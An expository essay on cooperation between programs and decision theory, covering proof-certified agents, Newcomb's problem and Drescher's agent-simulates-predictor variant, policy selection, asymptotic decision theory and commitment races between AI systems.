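A smart contract is a program that a network of computers runs jointly, so no single party can stop or change it. It can hold a deposit and release it under stated conditions, which makes it a strong commitment device for payments. But it can't detect whether a hotel has honored a booking, so someone has to report that to it. Ciliberto and colleagues see blockchains as one possible means of payment for their contracts.

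With hardware attestation, a chip in the computer measures the software that is running and signs the result. Someone elsewhere can compare this measurement with that of a public version, much as CliqueBot compares texts. Combining attestation with a proof covers the main gap in each, because the proof shows what the public version does and the attestation shows that this version is running. The travel contract combines the two so that anyone can host the gate. The parties then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the hardware's resistance to tampering.

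A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The owner of a secret model can publish a commitment, a short string that binds the owner to the model's weights without revealing them. The owner can then prove that this model produced a certain output. This doesn't require trusted hardware, but creating the proof takes far more computation than running the model.

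Such a proof covers only one output, so proving that the model chose to cooperate this time doesn't guarantee that it will cooperate with the next opponent. In principle, an owner could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a hidden program has a valid certificate. A reader would then know that the program follows the rule, but not how it works.

Duclaux and colleagues have a framework for such partial knowledge. Instead of the opponent's code, a program receives a probability for each program the opponent might have submitted. At one extreme, a single program has probability 1, as in an ordinary program game. At the other extreme, the probabilities are the same whatever the opponent submits, so they give no information about its code. A certificate for hidden code would fall in between, since it rules out every program without the certified property.

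It isn't clear yet how much time and computation a proof for every action would take in practice. Ciliberto and colleagues say that an evaluation should measure the time needed to find and check proofs and the number of requests that expire before this is done, but they don't report such measurements. The automated system in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* found most of its proofs about small programs without help. The travel agent's proofs involve different statements, however, many of them simple arithmetic, and the agent has to find them while prices and bookings change. Necula and Lee's figures show how much the times for finding and checking a proof can differ, though for much smaller programs and a narrower property.

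### Certifying the right thing

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means returning C. Outside such games, somebody has to define cooperation, and if the definition is bad, proving that an agent meets it doesn't show that the agent cooperates. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. The agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip.

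They suggest using AI systems to turn the parties' wishes into formal clauses and then look for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but would displease the parties. The parties could also reuse contracts that others have reviewed. These methods should catch many mistakes, but nobody can prove that a contract includes everything its parties care about.

The gate's reasoning may also be correct but rest on false information. For example, a booking service may send a genuine confirmation for a room that the hotel cancels an hour later. The contract can require a confirmation to remain valid until a stated time, but then someone has to make sure the hotel complies. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to list every such assumption, who answers for it, and what evidence supports it. The list shows the parties where they still depend on trust, but it doesn't remove the risk.

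The certified program must also be the one that acts. In a tournament this is easy, because the organizer runs the submitted programs. Elsewhere, a player could show its opponent a certified program and run a different one. Attestation can show which program is running on a particular machine, but not that the player has no second machine. The travel contract deals with this by giving the gate the passport, the deposit and sole authority over payments, so a second program would have nothing to act with. This works for money and documents, but not for secrets a player has already learned, because the player can always keep a copy.

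### Proofs about neural networks

An obvious objection is that the most capable agents are large neural networks, and that nobody knows how to prove much about their behavior. Rice's theorem, often cited as the reason, doesn't apply directly to a network that computes one output from an input of limited length. Such a network performs a fixed number of operations and always finishes, so one could in principle test it on every possible input. There are too many inputs to do this in practice. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷⁰ different inputs of just 100 fragments. An agent that calls the network repeatedly, keeps notes and runs other programs is closer to the general programs that Rice's theorem covers.

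A proof could replace these tests if the network's structure made general reasoning about it easy, but training doesn't usually produce such a structure. Even then, someone would have to state the property to be proved in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. That is feasible for "never offers less than five hours", but nobody has a formula for "negotiates in good faith".

The five-hour guarantee holds for any inner program that can't get around the outer one, so nobody has to prove anything about the network. The objection still applies to promises that depend on judgment, such as booking a hotel that suits a family. The travel contract leaves that judgment to another AI model, so the proof shows only that this model rated the hotel 7 or higher, not that the family will like it.

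If the parties can state a promise precisely, the gate can be less intelligent than the agent it controls. The agent has the harder task of finding the proofs, and it can use all its computing power to do so. If it doesn't find a proof, the family may miss a good hotel, but the agent still can't spend more than the agreed 2,000 euros.

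## Can greater computing power be a strategic disadvantage?

More computing power helps an agent find proofs and predict other programs, but it can also leave the agent worse off if the others know how it will use that power. The standard example is "agent simulates predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem. In it, an agent that can compute exactly what its predictor did gets $1,000, although a much weaker agent could get $1,000,000.

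### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to one-box, and leaves the box empty otherwise.

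| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that the predictor has already acted, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever it did. A friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both. The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. The predictor doesn't need to be perfect. If it is right with probability p whatever the agent chooses, one-boxers average 1,000,000p dollars and two-boxers average 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p) dollars, so one-boxers do better on average whenever p is above 50.05 percent.

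One-boxers have to explain how a choice can matter to a box that the predictor filled earlier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answers that a predictor this good must be running a simulation of the agent, so whatever the agent decides, it also decides inside the predictor. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagined having an exact double in the other half of the universe. To kill a bird there, he would only need to throw a stone in the right way here, because his double would do the same. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and considered it as good as real causation for getting things done. Two copies of CliqueBot are in much the same position, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem.

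### Drescher's variant

Aaronson's answer depends on the predictor simulating the agent. In 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a version without that simulation. The predictor knows only how the agent makes decisions and roughly how much computing power it has, and predicts the agent's choice with a short, high-level argument. The agent, however, has enough power to simulate the predictor in full. Drescher distilled this version from examples of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai and others had already discussed.

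Drescher's agent follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Such an agent considers each answer its program could give, works out the consequences in every part of the world that depends on that answer, and gives the answer with the best consequences. It ignores whatever is logically independent of its answer. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem it one-boxes, because the prediction depends on what its program does.

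In Drescher's version, the reasoning goes wrong:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what the opaque box contains.
2. It now regards the contents as certain, so they stay the same whichever action it considers.
3. Two-boxing therefore looks $1,000 better, and the agent two-boxes.
4. The predictor can foresee all this without knowing any details of the simulation. It only has to know that the agent will find out what is in the box and then take whatever pays more.
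5. It leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

The agent's simulation and the prediction are both accurate. A program consisting only of the instruction "take the opaque box" would have received $1,000,000, because the predictor could easily have deduced what it would do.

### Decisions based on proofs

To make this precise, researchers used agents that choose by looking for proofs about their own actions. The LessWrong user Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, wrote the ordinary Newcomb's problem as a program. In simplified form:

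```
box1 = 1000
if agent() = "both":
    box2 = 0
    return box1 + box2
otherwise:
    box2 = 1000000
    return box2
```

The agent has this text and its own source code. It searches for proofs of statements such as "if agent() = one box, the program returns 1,000,000," and then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The proofs are short here because putting "one box" into the program gives 1,000,000 and putting in "both" gives 1,000. The agent can therefore compare its actions without first working out which one it will take.

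This method has the same problem as DIMCID's rule, because an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. If the agent two-boxes, then "if it one-boxes, it gets nothing" is true. An agent that found a proof of this statement first might two-box because of it, which would make the statement true. The order in which an agent considers proofs therefore matters, and Nesov describes a safeguard against such misleading proofs.

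In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev gave a formal version of Drescher's problem. The agent considers all proofs up to length M and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The predictor considers only proofs up to length N, which is far smaller, but it has an extra axiom stating that the agent's axioms do not contradict one another. The predictor can then argue as follows:

1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will find a proof that the opaque box contains some amount X.
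2. It will therefore also find proofs that one-boxing brings X and two-boxing brings X + 1,000.
3. If it one-boxes anyway, it must have found another proof that one-boxing brings more than X + 1,000.
4. But if it really one-boxes, its axioms have now proved two different payoffs for the same action, so they contradict one another.
5. The extra axiom rules this out, so the agent will two-box.

The predictor's argument can be short because it doesn't have to establish what X is. A proof that traces the predictor's whole search could be astronomically long, so the agent needs an enormous M to carry it out. The predictor needs only enough room to show that the agent will succeed.

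### Stronger axioms against longer searches

Patrick LaVictoire, who writes on LessWrong as "orthonormal", later compared two arrangements. In both, one side can search for proofs without limit but has only the axioms of Peano Arithmetic. The other side considers only proofs up to length N but has ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger and prove that every theorem of Peano Arithmetic is true.

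The predictor fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will one-box. The agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and finally $0. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof, and two-boxes if it finds none.

| | Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, proofs up to N | Peano Arithmetic, no limit | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 |
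| Agent simulates predictor | Peano Arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, proofs up to N | Two-boxes, gets $1,000 |

In the first arrangement, the agent can reason about the predictor's endless search even though it cannot trace it. The agent's own search is finite, so Peano Arithmetic proves what the agent does. ZFC also proves that Peano Arithmetic proves nothing false. The agent therefore has a short proof that the box is full if and only if it one-boxes. It finds no proof that either choice brings $1,001,000 (assuming ZFC is consistent), then finds a proof that one-boxing brings $1,000,000, and one-boxes. The predictor traces the agent's search and fills the box.

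In the second arrangement, the predictor's search is the finite one, and the agent can trace it. If the box is full, the agent proves that two-boxing brings $1,001,000, so it two-boxes. If the box is empty, the highest payoff it can prove is $1,000 from two-boxing, so it also two-boxes. ZFC has a short proof that the agent two-boxes either way, so the predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

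The agent and predictor swap axioms as well as computing power, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of computing power. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent in the second arrangement cannot prove that the predictor is reliable. Two-boxing is then arguably the right choice. It is still worrying that the agent proves "if I one-box, I get nothing" and never considers that a one-boxer would have found the box full.

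*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second Level Oracles* gives the same two results without limiting proof length. LaVictoire credits the idea to Jessica Taylor. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers, in one step, questions that no program can settle. The agent and the predictor each have an oracle, but the side with the weaker axioms has the more powerful one. The agent one-boxes when the predictor has the more powerful oracle and two-boxes when the agent itself has it. So the result does not depend on a particular value of N or on one side running out of time.

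### The prisoner's dilemma

The same thing can happen in a program game. Consider a program that simulates its opponent and then plays its best reply:

```
BestReplyBot, reading the other program:
    run the other program on BestReplyBot's text
    return the move that pays most against the result
```

Defecting always scores higher with Axelrod's payoffs, so BestReplyBot defects whatever the result of its simulation. An opponent can tell this from the last line of its code and the payoffs, without running anything.

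Suppose BestReplyBot's opponent is DupocBot. There is no proof that BestReplyBot cooperates, so DupocBot defects. BestReplyBot simulates DupocBot's whole search, correctly concludes that DupocBot will defect, and defects too. Each gets 1 point. A second DupocBot in BestReplyBot's place would have got 3, even though it has far too little computing power to simulate its opponent's search.

### Chicken

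In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each can yield or drive on. The game differs from the prisoner's dilemma in the order of the two lowest payoffs. Being the only one to yield is humiliating, but a crash is worse. With Axelrod's numbers rearranged to fit, the payoffs are:

| | Other yields | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Drive on** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

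The best reply to a driver who yields is to drive on, and the best reply to one who drives on is to yield. If BestReplyBot meets a program that always drives on, it yields and gets 1 point while the other gets 5. Two players who could not predict each other might choose at random. If each yields a third of the time, neither can do better by changing, and each averages about 1.67 points. Because BestReplyBot can predict its opponent, it gets two-thirds of a point less than this average, and its opponent gets over 3 points more.

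*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a similar game in which a human and an agent that can predict the human each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this, and the agent writes 1 because any higher number would bring it nothing.

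The post also considers a smaller version in which the total must not exceed 3, and treats it as a relative of the prisoner's dilemma. Commenters pointed out that it is much closer to Chicken, since the best reply to a greedy opponent is to give way. Writing 1 guarantees the human $1. Writing 2 earns $2 if the agent predicts it and writes 1, but nothing if the agent predicts wrongly and also writes 2. If the agent is right with probability p, writing 2 earns 2p dollars on average, which is more than $1 when p is above 1/2.

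Steven Brams studied the extreme case, in which one player is omniscient, and called the result the paradox of omniscience. If two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 78 essentially different games. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* identifies six, including Chicken, in which neither player has a move that is always best and omniscience gives the other player its best outcome and the omniscient player a worse one. The other player has to know about the omniscience. In Chicken, a driver who doesn't know that the opponent is omniscient has no particular reason to expect it to yield.

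Prediction is often an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player gains nothing from being predicted, so a program that can compute its opponent's move wins every time. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) describes another case, in which players who all try to get the best outcome for one another end up with a worse one for everybody. An omniscient player would avoid this mistake.

### Where the loss comes from

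The agent in Drescher's problem simulates the predictor correctly, and its arithmetic is correct too. What goes wrong is that it treats the computed prediction as independent of its own policy. The simulation shows how the predictor responds to the program that the agent actually is, one that looks in the box and then takes whatever pays more. It does not show how the predictor would respond to a different program. If the predictor's short argument covers each of the following programs, the results are:

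| Program | Can it compute the prediction? | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | No | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Compute the prediction, then take the opaque box anyway | Yes | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | No | Empty | $1,000 |
| Compute the prediction, then take whatever pays more | Yes | Empty | $1,000 |

So a weak agent isn't guaranteed the million, and a powerful one can still get it. But only a program that can compute the prediction can make the mistake in the last row. A weaker agent has to treat the prediction as unknown, and may then notice that it depends on the agent's own decision. As Vladimir_Nesov puts it, comparing actions is useful only when more than one outcome is possible, and the powerful agent's simulation leaves it with only one.

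The prisoner's dilemma shows that simulation itself does no harm. MimicBot does almost the same computation as BestReplyBot, differing only in that it copies its opponent's move instead of playing the best reply to it. DupocBot cooperates with MimicBot if it finds a proof that MimicBot cooperates, and MimicBot then does the same. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists if DupocBot's budget is large enough, and both get 3 points.

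Chicken is a little different, because yielding is the best reply once the opponent has submitted a program that always drives on. But the opponent's author chose that program because BestReplyBot yields to it. Against a program that refuses to yield to such opponents, always driving on would bring 0 points, and the author might have chosen something else. One commenter on the number game compared the stubborn player to a rock resting on a gas pedal, which no intelligent driver can defeat. Others objected that a rock has no preferences and so can't win anything. A rock also can't respond to an opponent's policy, so the intelligent driver makes no mistake by yielding to it.

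Leaving extra computing power unused helps an agent only if the others can tell that the agent will leave it unused. If the predictor still expects the agent to look in the box and take both boxes, it leaves the box empty, and an agent that declines to look and takes only that box gets nothing.

### Is two-boxing a mistake at all?

Causal decision theorists, who judge an action by what it causes, would deny that the agent has made a mistake, because its choice cannot fill an empty box. Their opponents ask why they aren't rich if their choices are so rational. One reply, which *Newcomb University* lists in discussing a similar problem, is that an agent of this kind never faces the good outcomes. In Drescher's problem it can choose between $1,000 and nothing, and it chooses $1,000. Another reply is that the agent chooses correctly, even though everyone can agree that it would have been better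 to become a different kind of agent beforehand, or to send one.

The disagreement matters less for someone designing a program. The designer chooses the program before the predictor reads it, so even by the causal standard, it is better to submit a program that one-boxes.

The disagreement does matter to an agent that has to reason about itself during the problem. To judge its policy, it must suppose that its program gives a different answer from the one it actually gives, which is mathematically false. *On Functional Decision Theory* raises this problem for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. The paper points out that they don't explain how to calculate what would follow from such a supposition. It suggests a more ordinary one, "I am the kind of agent who chooses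 A," which is true of some possible agents. In Drescher's problem, an agent that supposes this would also have to set aside the prediction it has computed, because that prediction was about a different kind of agent.

### The dispute over fairness

No agent can do well in every decision problem. A problem could pay a million dollars only to agents that choose the alphabetically first option because it comes first. Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem as fair because the prediction depends only on the agent's decision, not on how the agent reaches it. The forum discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* asks whether Drescher's version is also fair.

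There is good reason to doubt that the problem is fair, because the payoff depends on how easily a predictor can prove what a program will decide, as well as on the decision itself. Suppose one program always takes only the opaque box, and another does so if the 10²⁰th decimal digit of π is even and otherwise takes both boxes. If the digit is even, the two programs make the same decision. But a weak predictor can prove this decision only for the first program, so under LaVictoire's rule the second finds the opaque box empty. One participant in the discussion had defined three classes of fair problems and found that Drescher's problem fits none of them, but left open whether a better definition would include it.

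Others questioned whether fairness is worth defining here. One reply was that a problem is fair if it captures part of a real situation, such as bargaining with someone who can predict you. The questioner answered that real situations can be unfair too, and that being worse off because you can predict others is just part of dealing with other agents. A further reply was that nothing seems to prevent a decision theory from handling this problem without doing worse elsewhere, so excluding the problem would only be an excuse for not solving it.

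The questioner suspected that doing well here means doing badly on other problems. The reply was that an agent could first identify the kind of problem it faces and then use whichever theory suits it, and that this combination would itself be a decision theory.

Another participant argued that the problem looks fair if the agent meets it many times. A predictor that learns from earlier rounds eventually discovers what the agent does, however obscure its code, so only the agent's policy matters. This is close to Axelrod's clarity, which an agent shows through its past moves. Suppose the predictor starts by expecting one-boxing and then always expects the agent to repeat its last choice, as tit-for-tat would. One-boxing every time is then the best policy if the next round counts for at least a thousandth as much as the current one. But this doesn't help an agent that faces the problem only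 once, or one that knows which round is the last.

### Can a weak predictor be right about a strong agent?

The story is consistent, because the predictor expects the agent to two-box and the agent does. Some readers thought the problem contradicts itself, because we assume that the predictor foresees the agent's choice when we work out what the predictor does, but that the prediction stays the same whatever the agent chooses when we work out what the agent does. However, only the agent makes the second assumption.

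A more technical complaint, from a commenter, is that Slepnev's version unfairly gives the predictor an axiom about the agent's consistency but gives the agent none about the predictor's. But the commenter noted that if each side had such an axiom about the other, both sets of axioms would become inconsistent. Without its axiom, the predictor's argument fails at the last step. Slepnev also didn't specify what happens when the predictor finds no proof. LaVictoire had it leave the box empty in that case.

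A weak predictor can also be right about some agents that can simulate it, though not all. No predictor can be right about an agent that finds out what the predictor expects and does the opposite, just as Turing's argument defeats any program that claims to predict whether every other program halts. But under LaVictoire's rule, the predictor finds no proof and leaves the box empty. The agent sees that the predictor treats two-boxers this way, so it takes only the empty box and gets nothing. An agent that wants money has no reason to do this, and the predictor only has to be right about agents that want money.

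## How could a more powerful agent avoid that disadvantage?

The agent in Drescher's problem loses the million because the predictor knows how it will use its computing power. Under the right conditions, the agent could win the million by committing to a policy while it still knows little, by learning from repeated play that the prediction matches its behavior, or by visibly giving up some of its computing power. But committing early can also force other agents to give way, and two agents that both commit early may end up with nothing.

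### Choosing a policy before knowing too much

Abram Demski, writing as abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed splitting the decision into two stages. The method uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which trading programs bet on the statements, and its probabilities become more reliable the longer it runs. If the agent has time for n steps, it does the following:

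1. It runs the inductor for a much smaller number of steps, f(n), such as the logarithm of n.
2. It uses these rough probabilities to estimate the average payoff of each policy on a list. A policy is a program that takes the inductor's later, better probabilities and returns an action.
3. It fixes the policy with the highest estimate, except that it occasionally picks one at random to learn how the others do.
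4. It runs the inductor for all n steps and does what the policy prescribes.

In the agent simulates predictor problem, the predictor also runs the inductor, but for fewer than n steps. Suppose the agent has time for a million steps and the predictor for a thousand. The agent fixes its policy after about 20 steps, the base-2 logarithm of a million. At that point it cannot yet know what the predictor will conclude, so it treats the contents of the opaque box as depending on its policy, and it chooses to one-box. The predictor can repeat those 20 steps, see which policy the agent fixed, and fill the box. The agent later computes that the box is full, but it still follows its policy and takes only that box.

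These numbers are far too small for a real inductor, and Demski's results hold only in the limit as n grows. The best policy also depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95 percent, the agent should one-box just over 95 percent of the time, which earns about $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to that probability, the agent should always one-box.

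### How early is early enough?

Demski calls policy selection "a dirty trick" because it works only if somebody chooses f well, and it includes no method for doing so. If the agent in the example waited for 2,000 steps, it would already know the prediction and would choose to two-box. If it chose after two steps, it would know almost nothing about arithmetic or predictors and might fix an absurd policy.

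The right moment also differs from problem to problem. Suppose a predictor asks the agent for $100 if a certain digit of π is odd. If the digit is even, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided it expects that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. An agent that doesn't know the digit gains $4,950 on average from a policy of paying, while an agent that knows the digit is odd sees only a loss of $100. With policy selection, the agent pays if the digit is too hard to compute in f(n) steps. If f grows more slowly, the agent also pays when the digit is easier to compute, but it chooses its policy using cruder beliefs. In the extreme case, it would pay even if the problem depended on whether 7 is odd, because it wouldn't yet be sure of the answer.

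Sometimes even an agent's first moment is too late to avoid the disadvantage. Demski imagines a creator who reads an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. The problem has the same structure as agent simulates predictor, except that the reward is existence instead of the million. But if the agent starts out with axioms about itself, it knows from the first step that the creator has decided to run it, so it has no reason to plant flowers.

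In the comments on the post, Richard_Ngo suggested using an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early stage. Martín Soto replied that this adds layers without removing the trade-off, because the earliest stage still has to choose with very little information. Soto considers the general problem unsolvable, since solving it would require an agent to already know which information it is better off ignoring. Researchers can still study which delays suit the situations that agents are likely to meet.

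Demski also concedes that the policy is locked in, so the agent can't keep thinking about whether a different one would be better. Soto later argued more broadly against such early choices in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He claimed that agents that make them probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they may stay trapped in their initial assumptions or fail to coordinate with one another.

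Timing doesn't seem to matter in at least one puzzle, Troll Bridge. An agent gets 5 points for staying and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent can reason that if there were a proof that crossing yields 0, it would cross only as an experiment, so crossing would yield 0. By Löb's theorem, which also lets DupocBot cooperate with its copy, such a proof therefore exists, and the agent doesn't choose to cross. Demski thinks this happens for any f that keeps growing, but had not checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments.

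### What the oracle proofs establish

LaVictoire's version of the problem shows that an agent can't solve it by having even more power. In *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second Level Oracles*, the predictor has ZFC and an oracle that can tell whether any ordinary program halts. The agent has a stronger oracle, which can also answer questions about programs that use an oracle like the predictor's. The agent's axioms are those of Peano Arithmetic plus every true statement of the form "all whole numbers pass this test", where a program can run the test on any single number.

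The proof depends on a lemma that, for any statement combining such claims with "and", "or" and "not", ZFC proves that the statement is true exactly when the agent's axioms prove it. The statement that the predictor expects one-boxing is of this kind. The predictor can therefore work out what the agent will prove in each case. As in the version with limited proofs, it concludes that the agent two-boxes whether or not the box is full.

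Since more power doesn't help, the cause must be the agent's axioms or its rule of taking the highest payoff it can prove. If the agent and the predictor swap axioms and oracles, the agent gets the million, but that changes the problem instead of solving it. The swap does suggest that an agent might gain by giving up the ability to simulate a predictor it trusts.

### Learning that the prediction depends on the agent

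Asymptotic decision theory is meant for an agent that faces the same problem round after round. The LessWrong user Diffractor explains it in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, which revises an earlier paper. The agent has a list of models of its situation. Each model takes a whole strategy as input and returns the payoff that the strategy would bring. For agent simulates predictor, the list might contain:

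| Model | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction follows the strategy | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The opaque box is always empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| The opaque box is always full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

In each round, the agent discards any model that predicts the wrong payoff for the agent's actual behavior. Among the rest, it picks the model with the highest attainable payoff and plays the strategy that would earn it. An agent that has been two-boxing for $1,000 can rule out the model in which the box is always full. Of the remaining models, the accurate one has the highest attainable payoff, $1,000,000, so the agent starts one-boxing. Once the predictor expects this, the agent gets the $1,000,000, which rules out the model in which the box is always empty.

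Receiving the million is also consistent with the model in which the box is always full, which predicts a payoff of $1,001,000 for two-boxing. If the agent acts on that model, the predictor will eventually notice, and the model will fail again. Diffractor claims only that the agent will converge to always one-boxing if it learns to use the accurate model.

Earlier agents built on logical inductors converge to two-boxing. They learn how much an action earns by occasionally trying it at random. A weak predictor can't foresee these experiments, so they don't change what is in the box, and the agent finds that two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists a second fault, that these agents can't choose as if they had not yet seen the result of a computation.

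Asymptotic decision theory needs fairly strong assumptions. The lists of models and strategies must be finite, and the agent must learn its true payoff soon after each round. With an infinite list, the agent's optimism could be disastrous. Suppose pressing a button always gives the agent an electric shock, but for every number n the list has a model in which the shocks stop after n presses. However many shocks the agent has had, the next press brings a reward in some model it hasn't ruled out, so it keeps pressing. An agent using the theory also doesn't pay in the problem with the digit of π.

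It is unclear what the theory guarantees in general. The original paper claimed to prove that picking the best strategy in a model does at least as well as every strategy on the list, but Diffractor found a counterexample. In it, the agent faces an opponent that chooses its move with the same probabilities as the agent, and the agent gets 1 point if their moves match. "Always left" and "always right" both earn 1 point, so the original method mixes them evenly, and the two players match only half the time. A commenter who had helped invent the theory agreed that the proof contained an error, but thought that a similar theorem might still hold. Diffractor proposed a weaker conjecture and suspected that it was false, but could not prove or disprove it.

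### Limits that others can see

The agent could also decline to simulate the predictor, or hand the decision to a simpler successor, such as a program whose only instruction is "take the opaque box". How much the agent gains depends on whether the predictor can see either restriction and whether the agent can undo it.

| Limit on the agent | Predictor expects | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
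| Visible and binding | One-boxing | The opaque box | $1,000,000 |
| Binding but hidden | Two-boxing | The opaque box | $0 |
| Visible but easy to undo | Two-boxing | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| None | Two-boxing | Both boxes | $1,000 |

A limit hidden from the predictor is worse than none, and one that the agent can undo is useless because the predictor can foresee that the agent will undo it. The successor therefore needs sole control of the choice, for instance through a small verified outer program, and it has to be in place before the predictor acts. If the original agent could still take the second box, the predictor would have to predict the original agent.

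The same method works in the prisoner's dilemma. BestReplyBot gets 1 point against DupocBot, but if it could delegate its move to its own DupocBot before its opponent read its code, both sides would get 3. In a repeated game, an agent might learn from experience to avoid long computations. Suppose its opponent tries to simulate it in every round, cooperates if the simulation finishes and shows the agent cooperating, and defects if the simulation takes too long. The agent can discover that it gets 3 points when it cooperates without a long computation, and at most 1 when it defects or computes for a long time before cooperating.

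The agent could keep simulating as long as it took the opaque box whatever the simulation showed. But others would have to verify that the result doesn't affect the choice, which is harder than checking that a short program contains no simulation. Demski faces a similar issue with policy selection, and would ideally want policies to be structured legibly, but doesn't require this.

A simple successor can't respond to anything its designer didn't foresee. For example, if the predictor is a fraud who never fills the box, the successor gets nothing, whereas the original agent would have taken the $1,000.

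### Racing to commit

In Chicken, an agent could hand the steering wheel to a program that always drives on. If its opponent foresees this, the opponent will yield. But the opponent can do the same, so each has a reason to commit before learning what the other will do.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this pressure affects all agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such agents make threats whenever they expect others to give in, and they give in to threats they believe. An agent that works out another's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it, even if the other agent won't make that commitment until next year. Greater power to predict others can therefore be a disadvantage.

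Policy selection creates this kind of race. If one driver fixes its policy after 20 steps and the other after 1,000, the second may be able to foresee the first's policy and yield. Each driver therefore wants a smaller f, the number of steps before it fixes its policy, than the other has, although both would choose more sensibly if they waited. Demski expected a difference in f to change such games dramatically but did not work out how.

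*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Suppose there are 100 units to divide. If only one system locks in the demand, the other can settle for the remaining 40. If both wait, they get 50 each. If both lock in the demand, they can't both get 60, and the resulting fight destroys everything.

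| | Other waits | Other locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Lock in 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Locking in is the best reply to an agent that waits, and waiting is the best reply to one that has locked in. The danger comes from the delay between a commitment and its verification:

1. The first agent locks its successor into demanding 60 units.
2. The second agent can't verify this yet, so it does the same.
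3. Both now read the other's successor and find that the demands add up to 120.
4. Neither successor can lower its demand, so both get nothing.

Each successor is easy to read by then, but nobody can act on what they read. If each agent locks in with a probability of 20 percent, neither can do better by changing. Each averages 48 units, and they fight in 4 percent of cases.

The agents don't have to be greedy for this to happen. Kokotajlo imagines two that commit early to punishing anyone who makes unfair demands, but have slightly different ideas of fairness. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and agent A can use all of them but agent B can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two shares, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A receives about 67 units and B about 33. If A has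 committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to Nash's, their demands add up to about 117, and each considers the other's demand unfair.

Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent may not foresee this problem in time to choose a better commitment, because it has an incentive to commit before it has thought for long, when it may be less wise than it will be later. A program can also bind itself by changing its code, which people find hard to do, so the fact that people rarely make devastating threats or fight destructive wars may not carry over to programs. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem, and claims only that the stakes justify much more work on them.

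### Ways out of the race

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, proposes that an agent not simulate the other until it has made its own commitment. The other side then gains nothing by rushing, because its early commitment can't influence the agent. But two agents that don't look at each other can still both lock in demands of 60. The author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now claims only that the method might keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

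Soto doubts, with good reason, that superintelligent agents would avoid these races just because they are so capable. Finding a fair agreement requires thinking about the other agents, which an agent in a commitment race wants to avoid.

A conditional commitment binds an agent only if the other accepts a matching one. CLR's agenda mentions a commitment to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other player has committed to the same strategy. CliqueBot works this way, and it doesn't matter which of two CliqueBots comes first. For the 100 units, both agents could commit to demanding 50 from anyone with the same commitment. They would still have to agree on the terms, which the agents with different ideas of fairness failed to do.

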